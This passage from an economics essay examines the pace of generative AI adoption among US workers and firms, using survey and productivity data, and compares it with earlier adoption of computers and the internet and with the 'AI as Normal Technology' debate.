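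They now repeat the survey every quarter. The St. Louis branch of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, publishes the results in its FRED database. The figures below come from the FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

| Quarter | Any use, adults 18–64 | Use for work, employed adults |
|---|---|---|
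| July–September 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| April–June 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

This series starts higher than the first paper did. The 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, in the journal *Management Science*, also puts the share using generative AI at all in late 2024 at 45 per cent, where the earlier version had 40. The revision equals about half a year of growth, so small differences in adoption between AI and older technologies mean little.

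### Starting dates, free software and hours of use

Bick and colleagues count computers from the IBM PC of 1981 and the internet from 1995, when it opened to commercial traffic. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. But three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from then, computers took seven years to reach a quarter of workers, not three. One could also count generative AI from 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to an earlier model, GPT-3, which would lengthen its time from two years to four.

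It is fairer to compare how fast each technology grew from a similar level of use, because that doesn't depend on choosing a starting date. The economists Autor, Katz and Krueger calculated from the government survey that computer use at work rose from 25 per cent in 1984 to about 47 per cent in 1993, or 2.4 points a year. AI use at work has risen by 6.8 points a year since mid-2024. Home internet access rose from 42 to 55 per cent of households in three years, while AI use rose from 45 to 55 per cent of adults in one year. By this measure, AI is spreading more than twice as fast as computers or the internet did.

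In 2022, 96.8 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, so nearly all of them already had what they needed to use ChatGPT, and its basic version is free. By contrast, someone who wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine. People will try a free service even if it is worth little to them, so fast adoption is weaker evidence of AI's value than it would have been for computers. Bick and colleagues accept this point.

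AI's spread may look slower when measured by hours of use instead of number of users, because a person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month counts as one user, the same as a programmer who uses it all day. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that, depending on the measure, generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the personal computer.

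According to survey figures in The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of employed adults who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. But workers used AI in only 4.1 per cent of all work hours at the start of that period and 6.3 per cent at the end.

Nobody recorded what share of work hours involved computers in 1984, but if the 25 per cent of workers who used one did so for a quarter of their time, the share was 6.3 per cent. Many of those workers were secretaries and clerks, who probably used computers for more of their time than that. So three years after the IBM PC, computers may well have taken up a larger share of working time than AI did three and a half years after ChatGPT. The comparison slightly favours computers, because the 1984 question would have covered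 terminals connected to the large machines that firms had owned for years.

### Surveys of firms

A much smaller share of firms than of workers report using AI. When the US Census Bureau began asking in September 2023, 3.7 per cent of firms said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, puts the share at 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 and 10 per cent in September 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the rate grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025.

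In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, which includes tasks such as marketing or drafting emails. The new wording immediately raised the share to 17.3 per cent, an increase equivalent to more than two years of growth. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the series by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising to 24.6 per cent by early October 2026.

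The wording then changed again, this time because of an executive order. The form now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this is the new name for AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two results with the new wording were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

Willison also recalls a false alarm from September 2025, when the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing that AI use among firms with at least 250 employees had slipped from about 14 to 12 per cent over the summer. The drop looked like the top of an S-curve. On the broader question, the share of these firms using AI rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October.

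Surveys of different groups give very different answers for roughly the same months, the winter of 2025–26:

| What the survey counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| American firms, each counted once | 18% |
| American firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Employed Americans who use generative AI for work | 41–43% |
| Firms in four rich countries, according to their executives | 69% |

The first two rows come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of Census data, and the last from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a hospital chain equally, and most firms are small. Some employees also use AI that their employer never bought. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, head of the online storage company Box, who saw the same thing in the early 2010s, when frustrated office workers signed up for Box without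 telling their IT departments.

Many firms that use AI don't use it for much. In the Census data, 57 per cent of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but averaged only 1.5 hours a week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI on more than 40 per cent of their job tasks, but at least half use it on under 3 per cent. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of small firms that had been through the bank's training programme, in which 86 per cent used AI but 15 per cent had fully built it into their core operations. These firms aren't typical, but a similar gap between using AI and fully integrating it is probably common elsewhere.

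### Which series are slowing

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. The table compares how fast each measure doubled in an earlier period and a later one. The figures for firms on the broader question use averages of three surveys to reduce noise.

| Series | Earlier period | Doubling time | Later period | Doubling time |
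|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | Nov 2023–Oct 2025 | 8 months | Oct 2025–Sept 2026 | 19 months |
| American adults, any use | Q3 2024–Q2 2025 | 3.5 years | Q2 2025–Q2 2026 | 4 years |
| Employed Americans, use for work | Q3 2024–Q2 2025 | 10 years | Q2 2025–Q2 2026 | 2.7 years |
| American firms, narrow question | Sept 2023–Sept 2024 | 18 months | Sept 2024–Sept 2025 | 16 months |
| American firms, broad question | Nov 2025–Apr 2026 | 26 months | Apr–Sept 2026 | 18 months |

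Growth has slowed in consumer use of AI but not in business use. ChatGPT added about 50 million weekly users a month in the first ten months of 2025 and about 36 million a month after that. Some people may have chosen rivals such as Google's Gemini instead, so growth in chatbot use overall has probably slowed less.

AI use among American adults has grown in a straight line, by 9.9 percentage points in both the first and latest years of the series, as one would expect near the middle of an S-curve. The ratio of users to non-users has grown by about half every year. At that rate, three-quarters of adults would use AI by the end of 2027. But home internet access grew at almost exactly this rate in the late 1990s and then fell well short of the same kind of projection.

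The ten-year doubling time for use at work is misleading because it includes a dip from 33.3 to 31.0 per cent in late 2024. That dip was about twice the survey's standard error and may have been partly chance. Growth since then has been much steadier. British firms are also adopting AI quickly. The share of firms with at least ten employees using it rose from about 12 per cent in September 2023 to 35 per cent in June 2026, doubling every 21 months, according to the ONS, the national statistics office.

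Firms expect this rapid growth to end soon. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that, on balance, only 4 per cent of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. The share of firms using AI in the Census survey rose by 7 points in less than one year. Firms may be underestimating their future use, though their shorter-term forecasts have been good. Around the turn of the year, firms in the Census survey expected AI use to reach 22 per cent within six months, and it was between 21 and 22 per cent in June and July.

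### Effects on output

American output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mutikani's Reuters report, *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. Economists had expected 2.8 per cent. One quarter's growth rate is a poor guide, since the government had just revised the previous quarter's figure from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. Over the whole year, output per hour grew by 2.1 per cent.

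Productivity growth has picked up over the longer run. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019. At the old rate, output per hour would double in about 47 years, and at the new one in 32. Workers' share of output also fell to 53.0 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Nordhaus would count a rising capital share as a sign of an approaching singularity, but a weak one, because many other things can raise it.

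Economists disagree about how much of the pickup in productivity growth to credit to AI. Most of the evidence so far is against Brynjolfsson's view that the gains from AI have begun to arrive. The pickup started three years before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, concludes that AI's effect on productivity growth still appears small and that the recent improvement probably reflects causes that came before generative AI. Fed research cited in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) attributes much of the gain to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labour. Hours worked have also barely grown, which an Oxford Economics economist quoted in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026)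 attributes to weak hiring and a slowly growing labour force.

The survey of workers gives a rough upper limit on AI's contribution to productivity. Respondents said AI saved them time equal to 1.6 per cent of all work hours in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Bick and colleagues estimated that savings of 1.4 per cent could raise productivity by 1.1 per cent. By the same ratio, savings of 2.2 per cent could raise it by about 1.7 per cent, or half a point a year since ChatGPT came out, though the gain since 2024 has been only about 0.3 points a year. Half a point a year would be a big contribution, but the true figure may be lower because people judge their own time savings badly and may not use the time they save to do more work.

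In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of nearly 6,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three.

*The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, found something similar. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year. The share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

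The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise by a matching amount. Releases would rise by 30 per cent if writing code made up 36 per cent of the work behind a release and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast, while people took as long as before to decide what to build, review it and test it. The download result is more worrying, because it suggests that some of the extra software is of little use to anyone.

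### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor think results like these should be expected. They divide progress into inventing new methods, developing products, early adoption, and diffusion through the economy. Better models speed up the first stage. The later stages depend on how fast people learn new habits, firms reorganise and institutions write new rules. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why a better model would make any of that much faster. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

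They expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the health software company Epic sold to hundreds of American hospitals. It did well in Epic's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a real hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Organisations that have had such experiences want to see a system work on their own premises before they rely on it, which takes time however good the system is.

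Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals were already using chatbots in serious work without waiting for their institutions. Levie's story about Box fits this, as do the surveys, which show much higher adoption among workers than among firms. But workers who adopt AI on their own mostly speed up their existing tasks. The large gains from electric motors came when managers redesigned factories, which individual workers could not do.

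The better argument against Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI agents could do part of the reorganising. An agent that can operate a computer as a person does could use a firm's existing programs as they are, write code to connect them, and take instructions in plain English. New firms could also organise their work around agents from the start. The Census data contain a small hint of this. AI use generally rises with firm size, but it is higher in firms with one to four employees (23.3 per cent) than in those with five to nineteen (21 to 22 per cent), perhaps because the smallest firms have very little to reorganise.

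I should expect agents to help most with the technical part of the work.

Firms still have to settle who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake, and persuade regulators and nervous managers to approve its use. The evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Large firms scaled up their use of agents in 2026, but no more of them reported higher profits than before. Between 2024 and 2026, METR's time horizons grew about tenfold a year, yet the time workers said they saved for each hour of AI use fell from about 23 minutes to 21.

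This evidence is early, though, and both sides would expect the first year or two to look disappointing. If agents deliver their full benefit sooner than the seven years that earlier computer spending took, firms that adopted them in 2025 and 2026 should report clear gains by about 2028.

### Why software spreads faster than cars and robots

OpenAI can give a new model to a large share of its 1.2 billion weekly users within days, but Waymo has to buy or build each additional car and needs permission for each new area. Factories keep their robots so long that a much better one would take over a decade to spread everywhere through ordinary replacement. Sales of humanoid robots have barely begun.

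Chatbots could also reach hundreds of millions of people before they were very reliable and improve afterwards, because users can check their output. Someone who asks for a draft can read it and throw it away, so a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten can still be worth using. A passenger can't check a left turn before the car makes it, so driverless cars have to be very reliable before anyone can use them, and so do household robots.

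The contrast is weaker for heavy use of AI, because agents need a lot of computing. Giving a million people as much agent use as OpenAI's median researcher, at $2,400 a day each, would cost $600 billion over 250 working days. That is not far below the big technology companies' planned investment for 2026, and a million people is less than 1% of American workers. Prices for a given level of ability will probably fall, and few jobs need that much computing. But chatbots spread quickly because each user needed little computing, and agents that work all day will spread only as fast as companies can build data centres or make the models cheaper to run.
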